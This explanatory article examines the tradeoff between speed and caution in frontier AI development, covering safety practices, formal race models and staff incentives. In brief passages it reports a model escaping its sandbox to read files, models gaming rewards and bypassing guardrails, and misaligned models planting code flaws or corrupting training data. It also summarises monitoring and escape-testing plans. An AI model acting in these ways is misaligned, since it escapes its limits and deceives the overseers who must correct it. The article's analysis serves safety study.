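# The tradeoff between speed and caution in AI development

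## What careful development asks of a company

The tradeoff between speed and caution in AI development is a company's choice between building more capable AI models sooner and taking more care over the harm they could do. It matters most for developers, which are companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI that build frontier models (AI models at or near the highest capability of their time). A developer employs people on capability research, which makes models able to do more, and on safety research, which makes models less likely to cause harm. Both draw on the same budget and computers. A developer's cost of caution is whatever it gives up by working more carefully than it otherwise would.

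Competition makes it harder for a company to be careful. Frontier developers are in a race, where arriving earlier than the others brings an extra reward. Much of the danger is a shared hazard, which one developer creates and others also bear. A company that spends three extra months on safety work bears the whole delay itself, while the public and its competitors get part of the benefit. The harm may also exceed anything the company could pay for. Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident might cost more than the entire insurance industry could cover, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

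### From training to release

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, divides general-purpose AI development into six stages, from data collection to monitoring after release. The stages overlap in practice, and a careful developer has work to do at each.

Staff and contract workers begin by collecting and cleaning the training data, a vast set of examples from across the internet. They can take precautions at this stage by filtering out examples that contain dangerous knowledge. During pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips process the data for weeks or months and adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet fitted to any particular use. Security matters from this point on, because a thief who copies the weights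 has the model without the safeguards its maker would have put around it.

Post-training refines the base model, partly through reinforcement learning, in which developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they do not. Much safety research concerns this stage because a reward only roughly captures what the developer wants. Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more capable models become better at gaming their rewards, and will bypass safety guardrails if cheating brings a higher score.

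Developers alternate training with testing. Anthropic, for example, saves snapshots of a model during training, keeps a version with no safeguards for comparison, and brings in outside evaluators. It publishes the results alongside the model. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also disclosed that an outside tester had seen the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed environment meant to contain it, and read files outside. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

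The first of those findings matters because of the company's safety framework, its published policy on which safeguards it requires at each level of capability. Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. But a framework can only be as good as the tests behind it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that test results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be afterwards.

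The developer next builds the model into a product, with a chat interface, other software and safeguards. A common safeguard is a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks for dangerous requests or answers and blocks or reroutes them. A developer can also restrict who gets the model. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a preview of its Mythos model to about 150 organisations, by TechSpot's count, that defend against cyberattacks or provide critical software. Anthropic made wider release conditional on stronger safeguards. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of the safeguards lifted, to a small group. After release, developers monitor what happens and make corrections. They combine safeguards across training, release and monitoring so that the failure of one does less damage. The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025)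 calls this strategy defence in depth.

Release is late to start being careful, though, because a developer's own staff often use a model first. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) list the work that models do inside these companies: AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating other models and safety research itself. They note that Anthropic has disclosed an average fourfold productivity gain among staff who used Mythos Preview, which gives a developer a strong reason to use a new model early. But a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its makers did not intend, could plant flaws in the company's code or corrupt the training data of its successors. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) had already treated internal use as a key source of both benefit and risk, because companies would run the most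 advanced systems in-house before anyone else had them. By late 2026 there had been actual incidents. Mills attributes the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to unreleased models, and an Anthropic spokesperson told her that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

The most drastic form of caution is a pause, in which a developer stops training or running a model until it knows how to go on safely. Much depends on what its rivals do. A slowdown is unilateral if one developer slows or pauses while its rivals remain free to continue, and coordinated if several developers slow under a common rule that each can check. Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating in November 2026 whether to train new models at all, and the Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us." Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files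 Its S-1*, is less generous. He reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow the frontier only if the whole industry does. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses AI to speed up its own AI development. The spokesperson and Mowshowitz can both be right, since delaying one model is a much smaller step than giving up a place at the frontier.

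### What a developer pays

Caution takes up a developer's resources, time, management attention and staff goodwill, and it reduces product quality. The use of resources is the easiest to see, because people and computers working on safeguards are not making the model more capable. After the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules that its biology classifier follows. Its staff consulted experts inside and outside the company, prepared new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful requests (Anthropic, *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

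Careful development takes time as well as money. In a race, a developer can lose its lead because of a delay, even if the work that caused the delay was cheap. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that the company had put off pre-training a recent model to allow for more security. OpenAI told her that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

Caution can also leave customers with a less capable or more expensive product. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a question about a lab result or a symptom could send the user to a weaker model. The company expected this to frustrate people with legitimate questions. It accepted a worse product because waiting for a better classifier would have delayed the launch by weeks or months. Anthropic said at launch that its safeguards as a whole triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but that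 average doesn't show how much more the block affected people working in biology. The August revision cut biology-related diversions by about 85%, though Anthropic said professional biologists and drug developers still could not use the model for their work.

The alignment tax is the part of the downside of caution that makes the model itself perform worse or cost more to run. Most of the Fable 5 loss came from a separate filter around the model, so Anthropic could reduce it without retraining the model.

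There is less evidence for the remaining two burdens. It comes from "'Carefully Bootstrapped Alignment' is organizationally hard", which Raymond Arnold posted in March 2023 on LessWrong, a web forum where people discuss AI risk. Arnold, who works for the organisation that runs the forum, was reasoning from his own experience as a manager and had no documented case from an AI company. He had found it hard to think while people waited for his direction. A manager who pauses a dangerous project has the same problem. Telling everyone to stop demoralises them, and if left to find their own work, they may carry on with capability research unsupervised. Finding them other work takes up attention that the manager needs for the danger itself.

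Staff may also become frustrated or leave. A capability researcher who disagrees with a pause can resign and continue the same work at a company with fewer restrictions. The careful developer then loses a skilled employee, and the danger moves to the other company. Staff who want more caution can also be frustrated. Employees who knew the risks of the unreleased models told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

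### The plan that needs a company able to stop

Arnold came to these costs by way of a plan for building advanced AI safely. Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, and "bootstrapping" it means using weaker systems to help align stronger ones. He had heard one version in a talk by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris and seen a similar one in OpenAI's published approach. Arnold set out the common core in four steps, which come to roughly this:

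1. Build a weak AI system that helps researchers find ways of aligning a stronger one.
2. Increase the power of the systems gradually, keep each one in check with the methods found so far, and use it to find better methods.
3. Run the company so that staff really do apply those methods every time, and pause if the next system would be too dangerous.
4. Arrive at a powerful, aligned system and do something useful with it.

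Most of the debate Arnold had seen was about the first two steps: whether weak systems could help with the hard parts of the problem, and whether the methods would still work on a system much more intelligent than people. He granted, for the sake of argument, that the technical side could succeed, and focused on the third step, which advocates of the plan usually left unstated.

In Shlegeris's version, as Arnold remembered it, some AI systems assist with alignment research, others try to work out how those assistants function, and others watch for odd behaviour. Researchers also stage situations in which a system seems to have a chance to escape, to see what it does. The people in charge must use what they learn to decide, before each increase in power, whether the next generation is safe to run, or whether it might, for instance, copy itself onto the internet and start acquiring resources.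 Such failures are independent enough that ruling out one does not rule out the rest.

If a company cannot stop when its tests reveal danger, the dangerous system arrives on the same day as it would have without them. Arnold wanted an indefinite pause to be a real possibility at every round. He also wanted everyone with power over the project to regard readiness to stop as one of their main duties, including the engineers, who could take their insights to another company. He wrote that a team without that readiness in effect has a plan to "build AGI and cause a catastrophic outcome". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly human abilities in all areas.

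He doubted that many companies had it. Slow and careful work is annoying, staff who doubt the risk tend to work around the rules, and people who take the risk seriously are hard to find or to train. His standard was the high reliability organisation, such as a nuclear power plant or an aircraft carrier, which does hazardous, complex work with very few serious failures. He thought a company would need years to become one and should start before its systems were dangerous.

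The leaders and researchers Arnold spoke to agreed that the organisational problem was important, and he guessed that they ranked it among their top seven concerns. He believed that it had to be in the top three or it would not get done, and that catastrophe would follow. He conceded that he might not be able to persuade someone with different experience. His view rested on a decade of trying to change how groups of people work. That experience is a reason to take the difficulty seriously, but it is a weak basis for saying "inevitably", as he did.

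Parts of the plan are now ordinary practice. In prospectus passages that Nolan quotes, Anthropic says its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, "including our safety research". It also warns that misaligned behaviour could undermine that work. Whether the plan is wise remains in dispute. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, builds on his earlier argument that people should try extremely hard to use AI labour on the alignment problem. Michael Dickens, in *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* (2025), calls it a bad plan because companies that think the problem is too hard for them would be trusting an untried technique to solve it. Arnold's concern applies whoever is right, because even someone who shares all of Carlsmith's hopes for AI labour needs a company that will stop when the work goes badly.

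His argument conflates three questions that need different evidence: how large the burdens of caution are, who bears them, and whether a company can reduce them through training or selection. Annoyance doesn't measure their size, and the Fable 5 case suggests that a burden that looks severe at launch can shrink a good deal within a couple of months. Even a small burden can decide a race if only one company bears it, while a large one may change little if every rival bears it too. Selection includes the company's choices about whom to hire, promote or keep, and people's own choices to join or leave. Staff who believe in the rules will probably resent and evade them less, but their belief won't win back the weeks a competitor has gained.

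## What formal models say about racing and safety

Economists and game theorists have built models of AI races to work out how fast developers would go when each one's best choice depends on what its rivals do. They make assumptions about what each developer wants and can do, then look for an equilibrium, a set of choices from which no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. The results depend heavily on the numbers assumed, so the models are more useful for finding which features of a race matter than for predicting how one will end.

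### One choice of safety level

In the simplest model, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

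Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. A team that lowers its safety level by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more than losing to an equally careful rival. But with n teams it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

s = μ / (e × n),

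or at full safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams and both μ and e equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams halve their enmity, they take full precautions. A higher μ also helps, because skill then counts for more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

In this model, disaster is more likely when teams know more about capabilities. If each of the two teams in the example learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a team that knows it is weak takes risks to compensate. The chance is also 67% if both teams know each other's capabilities as well as their own, because a leader with a close rival cuts its safety level to stay ahead. Armstrong and his co-authors thought that real AI organisations in 2013 were close to the case where teams don't know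 any capabilities, since they knew their own resources but had little idea which routes would lead to powerful AI. Developers now publish test scores with each release, so they have largely lost the protection of not knowing.

More teams usually mean more danger, but they reduce it when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. In that case, only weak teams skimp on safety, and the winner is less likely to be weak in a larger field. With enmity between teams (e) at 0.5 and the importance of capability (μ) at 6, the formulas in Armstrong and colleagues give a 2.1% chance of disaster for two teams and 0.5% for five.

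### A race in many rounds

*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race of W rounds in which careful teams are slower. A safe team pays a cost c each round and moves at speed 1, while an unsafe team pays nothing and moves at speed s > 1 (s now stands for speed). Each round the teams share a market benefit b in proportion to their speeds. The first to finish wins a large prize B, split equally if teams tie. A team that always ignores precautions has a probability p of a disaster that wipes out its earnings. Each round, others may also discover its conduct, in which case it earns nothing that round. The model follows a population of teams that tend to copy whoever is doing well.

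In a short race, the prize is much larger than any other payoff, and two comparisons determine the outcome. Payoffs are counted per round, so finishing s times faster multiplies them by s.

1. What would the teams prefer as a group? Two safe teams get half the prize each. Two unsafe teams get the same half s times faster, but keep it only with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being safe if 1 > s(1 − p), which is the same as p > 1 − 1/s.
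2. Which behaviour spreads? A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team gets half against an unsafe rival and all of it against a safe one, again multiplied by s(1 − p). Adding up each team's results, safety spreads if 1/2 > (3/2) × s(1 − p), or p > 1 − 1/(3s).

For a team that gains 50% in speed by skipping safety precautions, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, the teams earn more by being unsafe, and unsafe behaviour spreads. Above 78%, safety spreads without regulation. Han and colleagues call the range in between the dilemma zone, where every team would be better off if all were safe, but unsafe behaviour still takes over. The zone grows with the number of teams, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one unsafe team, which then wins.

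Neither threshold includes the cost c. If the prize is large and close, the time a developer loses to safety work affects its decision, but the amount it spends on that work hardly matters.

Only part of the dilemma zone is a prisoner's dilemma, the label people often give this situation. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither did. Against an unsafe rival, cutting corners is always the better choice, because a safe team wins nothing. Against a safe rival, it is better only while p is below 1 − 1/(2s), or 67% in the example. Between 67% and 78%, a team that trusts its rival to be careful does best by being careful too, and unsafe behaviour spreads because trusting is risky. Credible reassurance could be enough to stop that kind of race, while in a true prisoner's dilemma somebody has to change the payoffs.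 *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, also disputes the label. Its answer, like that of Han's game, depends on the probability of doom, which readers can set with sliders.

When the prize is very far away, safe behaviour dominates instead. If disaster is also unlikely, the teams are more careful than is good for them, so Han and his co-authors suggest that regulators should then encourage risk-taking. But they measure welfare by the competitors' average payoff, which leaves out the public. The result therefore only weakly supports encouraging anyone to take risks that the public shares.

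The model also has every team compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, reran it on networks where a few teams have many competitors and most have few. Unsafe behaviour became much less common, and a regulator could influence the whole population through the few well-connected teams. On a regular grid, where every team has the same number of competitors, the results were almost the same as in the original model. The original is probably closer to the situation of frontier developers, since there are only a handful and most compete with all the others.

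### Racing for something not worth having

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that each divide a limited budget between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, while spending on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises.

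There is also a critical number of companies above which they keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value, while with fewer companies, one that achieves AGI can expect to gain from it. Dziuda explained in a 2026 article from UChicago Harris, the University of Chicago's public policy school, that companies keep racing because a catastrophe hits a company whether or not it took part, so it "may as well participate" and hope to win. Tan's *The Suicide Region* reaches a similar result for states, which in his model deploy AGI early despite expecting to lose by it.

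A rule that binds every company relieves each one of the pressure to give up safety for speed, so a company may want such a rule for selfish reasons. This could explain why AI executives warn about catastrophe and ask for regulation while they keep investing billions of dollars in AI.

Extra resources always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on risk reverses at the critical number of companies. Below that number, they can make development safer, because each company has enough for both safety and capability. Limiting computing power could then increase risk. In some settings, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues see more promise in having fewer competitors, a cautious public project, or a way for companies to commit themselves to going slowly. They expect rivals to respond to a credible commitment by slowing down too.

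### Gan's three developers

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much the rivals would slow. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three developers each divide their computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research always gets 5%, so each developer decides only how to split the rest between capability research and customers. Each developer's total computing power doubles every six months regardless of how it is split.

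Keeping a model of a given capability in use adds risk every month, and training a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, adds risk with every step up in capability. Safety knowledge reduces both risks. A year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later capability level to about 36% of what it would have been. A slower developer therefore reaches each level knowing more about safety, but also spends longer at each one.

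Slowing down takes less time than one might expect. If x is the share of computing power in capability research and T is the length of the takeoff period in months, then

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(0.50/x) × (2^(18/12) − 1).

In the starting case, developers put half their computing power (0.50) into capability research and finish in 18 months. The equation uses a square root because four times as much research computing only doubles the pace. Halving the research share makes x 0.25 and the square root 1.414. Multiplying that by the last bracket, which is 1.828, gives 2.586. The right-hand side is therefore 3.586, and T is 12 times the base-2 logarithm of 3.586, or 22.1 months. A developer that halves its capability research finishes only about four months later, partly because it reaches the later stages with more computing power.

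Three factors determine how fast the developers go. The first is discounting, which makes a payoff worth 0.25% less to them for each month it is delayed. The second is the shared hazard. A catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stand to gain, but a developer that slows down alone removes only a third of the danger that all three would remove together, and it waits just as long as if they had all slowed down. The third is a contest for commercial leadership, which is worth half of everything at stake. Each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three if all three were level.

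Gan combines these forces into a hurdle, the amount of danger that one more month of delay must remove before a developer will accept it. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the monthly rates added up over the takeoff period, so that a total of 1.39 means a 75% chance of catastrophe. With N developers, a discount rate r, a contest sensitivity κ (how strongly a head start affects the odds) and a prize share π, the hurdle in a race is

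N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.0825.

If a common rule sets one research share for all three developers, the hurdle is only r, or 0.0025. The delay to all three then counts, and one of them still wins the prize. A racing developer therefore requires 33 times as much safety in return for a month's delay as it would under the common rule. The table gives the results.

| Arrangement | Computing power in capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
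|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three developers, prize unaffected by speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The last row is close to a halt in capability research. Gan chose it as the share that would be best for the developers if they all adopted it. He left out the public's losses in a catastrophe and the benefits to customers, so the 69 months measures how far competition pushes companies from their joint interest, not the right speed for society.

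A unilateral slowdown reduces the risk much less than the common rule would. If one developer alone cuts its research share to 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. That is 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. By Gan's contest formula, the careful developer's chance of winning the prize drops from one in three to about 1%.

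Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are right that rivals can slow down when one developer shows restraint, but in Gan's model they do so only if the prize is large enough. With three developers, a little restraint by one makes the others slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each developer would keep anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. In Gan's main example, the prize is worth exactly three times that amount, so a small cut has no effect on the rivals and only a large one does.

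In the model, if every developer published every capability finding immediately, none could get ahead and each would bear all the danger its research added, so they would slow to the same pace as under the common rule. This is an ideal case, because real releases are late and incomplete, and foreign rivals can read them too.

The other policy is auditing. Gan applied the model to the safety audits in a voluntary White House accord of September 2026 and concluded that they would not slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much from speeding up. If the audits made every developer raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the racing developers would respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%. The chance of catastrophe would fall by 21 points to 53.6%, which is still a large benefit from a policy that does not target speed. With the same safety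 effort and a common rule, the chance would be 4.1%. Gan's conclusion follows almost directly from his assumption that audits affect only safety work. His model does not include auditors with the power to delay a release, who would affect speed too.

### What the 18 and 69 months rest on

Gan assumed that racing developers put half their computing power into capability research, then calculated how sensitive the contest would have to be for this to be an equilibrium. The speed of the race therefore follows from his assumption and is not a finding of the model. If the contest were half as sensitive, the developers would put 8% of their computing power into capability research and take 29 months, with a 49% chance of catastrophe.

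The other main inputs, including the 18 months, the 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed and the number of companies, come from a worked scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan calls these inputs illustrative. If the chance of catastrophe is 25%, the common rule removes 21 percentage points of risk instead of 69. In surveys of AI researchers that Gan also cites, the median estimates are 5 to 10%, though these are not estimates for a takeoff at full speed. Below about 12%, no contest sensitivity reproduces the assumed race, because impatience and the shared hazard alone push developers beyond the race assumed.

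The contest's share of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule is also uncertain, because it depends on the order in which Gan removes the contest and the shared hazard. If Gan removes the contest first, 91% of the gap disappears. If Gan removes the shared hazard first, the contest accounts for only 39%. The two forces multiply each other, so neither figure is the single correct share. The average of the two is 65%, or 44% in the scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe.

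Slowing down can even add danger. The model counts risk only until the end of the takeoff period, because it assumes that a top-level AI still under control would help align its successors. If the danger comes entirely from the time capable models are in use, and is the same at every level, a slower developer is exposed to it for longer. The same happens in Gan's main example if he removes safety learning. Every extra month then adds risk, and even a common rule would not slow anyone down. A slowdown helps in this model only if people learn enough about safety during the extra months to outweigh the longer exposure.

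### When developers can watch and respond

In Gan's model, developers set their research shares once, but in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two companies can change their speed at any moment, to anything between a complete pause (0) and full speed (1). A safety threshold represents the state of alignment research or institutions, and rises at a constant rate g, slower than full speed. While the more capable company is above the threshold, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

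Each company can race, or it can pace itself by staying at the threshold and advancing only as fast as safety improves. Which choice is stable depends on the effective hazard, a single number for how dangerous it is to race from the threshold onward.

- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and lasting restraint is not. The companies lose more growth by pacing than they save in danger.
- Between that and (1 − g)α, both are equilibria. The companies would usually prefer to pace, but each will race if it expects the other to.
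- Above (1 − g)α, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Even against a rival that never slows, a leader gains by pausing at the threshold for a while.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1, so an effective hazard of 0.9 puts the companies in the middle range. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up with 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races from the start. That difference of about 1.5% is enough to make the leader race. If the rival would also stop at the threshold once it caught up, slowing down would be the better choice for the leader.

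High risk can therefore stop a race between companies that care only about profit. In Gan's main example, the race continues even at a 75% chance of catastrophe. One reason for the difference is that in Fudenberg and Koh's model, the more capable company alone determines the danger. It can remove all of the added risk by slowing down, at least until its rival catches up, while each of Gan's developers controls only a third of the risk. High risk also has to come early enough to stop the race. If capability is already far above the safety threshold, the leader keeps racing, because it would lose too much growth by waiting for safety to catch up and would remain exposed in the meantime.

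Pacing is easier to sustain when safety progresses faster and when companies are more patient. But racing can remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the companies can advance.

In the middle range, a threat can keep both companies restrained. Each paces as long as the other does, and races forever once the other breaks away. The threat works only if each company learns soon enough that the other has broken away, so Fudenberg and Koh add a delay between building a model internally and deploying it where the rival can see it. A longer delay lets the company that breaks away build a bigger lead before its rival reacts, and restraint collapses if the delay is too long. If the effective hazard is above the upper boundary, restraint survives any delay.

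This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where knowing more about rivals made disaster more likely. The results differ because Armstrong's teams choose a safety level once, so they can use what they know only to judge how many corners to cut, while Fudenberg and Koh's companies can also use it to reward restraint and punish cheating. Frontier developers adjust their plans continually, so Fudenberg and Koh's model is the better guide on this point, and it gives an argument for disclosing what internal AI models can do.

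### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, approached the problem without equations while all three were at OpenAI. By cooperation they mean that each company keeps up an acceptable level of investment in safety, security and social impact. Companies can do that and still compete hard on everything else. They name five conditions that favour it, most of which have a counterpart in the models:

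- **High trust.** In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range, what each company expects of the other decides whether they race or pace.
- **Shared upside.** All the companies gain a lot if everyone cooperates, as Gan's developers would under a common rule.
- **Low exposure.** A company loses little if it is careful and its rivals are not. Gan's lone careful developer, with its 1% chance of the prize, is an extreme case of the opposite.
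- **Low advantage.** A company gains little by cheating on the others, for instance because a head start barely improves its odds.
- **Shared downside.** Everyone loses heavily if nobody cooperates. This is the force that makes permanent racing unstable at high risk.

Askell and colleagues propose that companies correct false beliefs about AI development, work together on shared research and engineering problems, open more of their work to oversight, and strengthen the incentives to meet safety standards. Of these, oversight has the clearest support in the later models, because it shortens how long a company can cheat undetected.

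They also ask why drug companies, which gain from reaching the market early, do not keep cutting back on safety to beat their rivals. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers already make a drug company pay for much of the harm an unsafe product does. AI companies face weaker versions of those pressures, partly because customers and regulators cannot easily judge how safe a model is.

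All of this depends on how much a developer gains by being ahead. Askell and her co-authors concede that in AI the advantage may be weak or absent. A later entrant can build on the leader's research, learn from its customers and wait for clearer regulations, and some studies of other industries find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. A developer that can catch up easily loses much less by spending three extra months on safety work.

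## Why staff incentives tend to favour speed

Game theorists usually treat an AI company as a single decision-maker, but its employees have their own salaries, workloads and careers to think about. A company whose leaders want to be careful can still move too fast if its staff gain more from speed than from care. Economists have a standard explanation for how this happens when an employer can see one part of a job better than another.

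### Paying for what the company can measure

Suppose an engineer at an AI company is responsible for both output, such as a more capable model, and care, such as checking training runs for signs of trouble. Her employer can judge output by test scores and release dates. Care is much harder to judge, because a run without problems looks the same whether she checked it thoroughly or was lucky. Holmstrom and Milgrom studied jobs of this kind in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using schoolteachers and home builders as examples.

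Their key assumption is that the burden on the worker depends only on her total effort, however she divides it between the tasks. Up to a certain total, she enjoys working and needs no extra pay. Beyond that, each additional hour is harder than the last.

Suppose the engineer is happy to work 40 hours a week. On a fixed salary she doesn't mind how she divides them, so she will spend 30 hours on output and 10 on checking if her manager asks. Then the company adds a bonus of $20 for each hour's worth of output. Every hour she moves from checking to output now earns her $20 without tiring her more. In the model she moves all ten, and she would do the same for a bonus of $1. She also works some overtime, all of it on output.

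To get the checking back, the company would have to pay as much for an hour of care as for an hour of output. If it can't measure care, it can't pay extra for it, so it has to stop paying extra for output. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that when a job is worthless without the unmeasured part, a fixed wage is better than any wage that rises or falls in proportion to measured output. They think this helps explain why so many employees get a fixed salary even when their output is easy to measure.

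Most tasks compete less completely than this. In a more general version, and with a perfect measure of output, the best bonus for an hour of output is

bonus = value of an hour of output − k × value of an hour of care,

where k is the number of hours of care lost for each extra hour of output. If an hour of output is worth $100 to the company, an hour of care is worth $150 and k is 0.5, the bonus should be $25. An employer who forgot about care would pay $100. But k can also be negative, because doing one task sometimes makes the other easier. At −0.2 the bonus should be $130, and rewarding output makes people more careful. The theory therefore predicts a bias towards speed only where care and capability research compete for the same people's time.

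Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. A developer does roughly this when it sets up a separate safety team. It can't leave all the caution to that team, though, since the person running an experiment is often the first to see a model behave oddly. Rules can also replace pay incentives. If a safety framework forbids release before certain tests, nobody gains by skipping them, as long as staff follow the framework.

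Teamwork further weakens the reward for care. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmstrom (1982) analysed free-riding, in which people put in less effort because each does all of their own work but gets only a share of what it produces. If 200 people share a bonus pool equally, someone whose extra checking saves the pool $10,000 gets $50 of it. Holmstrom's solution is an owner outside the team who can pay its members less in total than they produced. The owner could, for example, cancel everyone's bonus after an accident. Each member would then have a lot to lose from anyone's carelessness, but everyone would also have a reason to hide an accident.

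### No credit for the accident that didn't happen

Promotion can favour speed even in a company that pays no bonuses. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, Repenning and Sterman (2001) drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries including chemicals, oil, semiconductors and cars, to explain why programmes to improve quality so often fail. Most of the companies rewarded people who rescued projects at the last minute over people whose work had prevented a crisis. One project leader told them he had risen by making such rescues. Over time, people promoted this way fill the senior posts and promote others like themselves.

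Managers also learn the wrong lesson from putting pressure on staff. In an example from Repenning and Sterman, a manager demands six more productive hours a week from each worker. The workers find two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training, maintenance and improvement work. The manager sees only the six-hour gain, so she overestimates the effect of her pressure by a factor of three. The damage from the skipped work appears months later, so it looks like a new problem and she responds with more pressure.

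Workers add to the confusion by hiding what they have skipped. Engineers at one company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because each overstated their progress and hoped somebody else's defects would be discovered first. These studies examined quality and maintenance rather than safety at AI companies, but safety work has the same features that caused the trouble: it takes time now, its benefits come late, and it is easy to drop unnoticed.

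### What a shareholder gains from a delay

Many AI company employees receive part of their pay in shares, which gives them an interest in the whole company and not only in their own measured output. Suppose an employee holds $5 million in shares, delaying a release would cut their value by 5%, or $250,000, and an accident would wipe them out. If she thinks only about money, the delay is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of an accident by more than about five percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 3% to 1% would be worth about $100,000 to her and cost her $250,000, though people outside the company might well think it worthwhile.

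The five-point threshold is the same for someone with $50,000 in shares as for someone with $50 million. The size of the holding matters once the calculation includes the employee's other losses. An accident might injure or kill her, and she might find it hard to live with having helped cause one. If avoiding all that is worth $10 million to her, on top of her $5 million in shares, she has $15 million at stake, and the delay is worthwhile for her once it cuts the risk of an accident by 1.7 percentage points. The table applies the same $10 million to three holdings.

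| Shares held | Loss from the delay | Cut in risk needed, money only | Cut in risk needed, with safety and conscience |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $2,500 | 5 points | 0.025 points |
| $5 million | $250,000 | 5 points | 1.7 points |
| $50 million | $2.5 million | 5 points | 4.2 points |

The more shares employees hold, the less their other concerns affect the decision. Some still act on those concerns by resigning or signing petitions.

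Several of the assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The money-only threshold rises to 25 points if an accident would destroy only a fifth of the shares' value, and it also rises if the employee can sell before an accident. It falls if most of her savings are in the company, since many people would accept a small but certain loss to avoid ruin. The delay might not lower the share price at all. Harm to everyone else affects the calculation only through her conscience and any damages the company would have to pay.

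Shares still give employees more reason to be careful than an output bonus does, because an accident lowers the shares' value. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a worker who owns the whole of a productive asset may even use it too cautiously unless the contract also rewards output. But an employee who owns a thousandth of a company receives only a thousandth of what her checking saves it, so she still has an incentive to free-ride.

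### How staff wear down a careful plan

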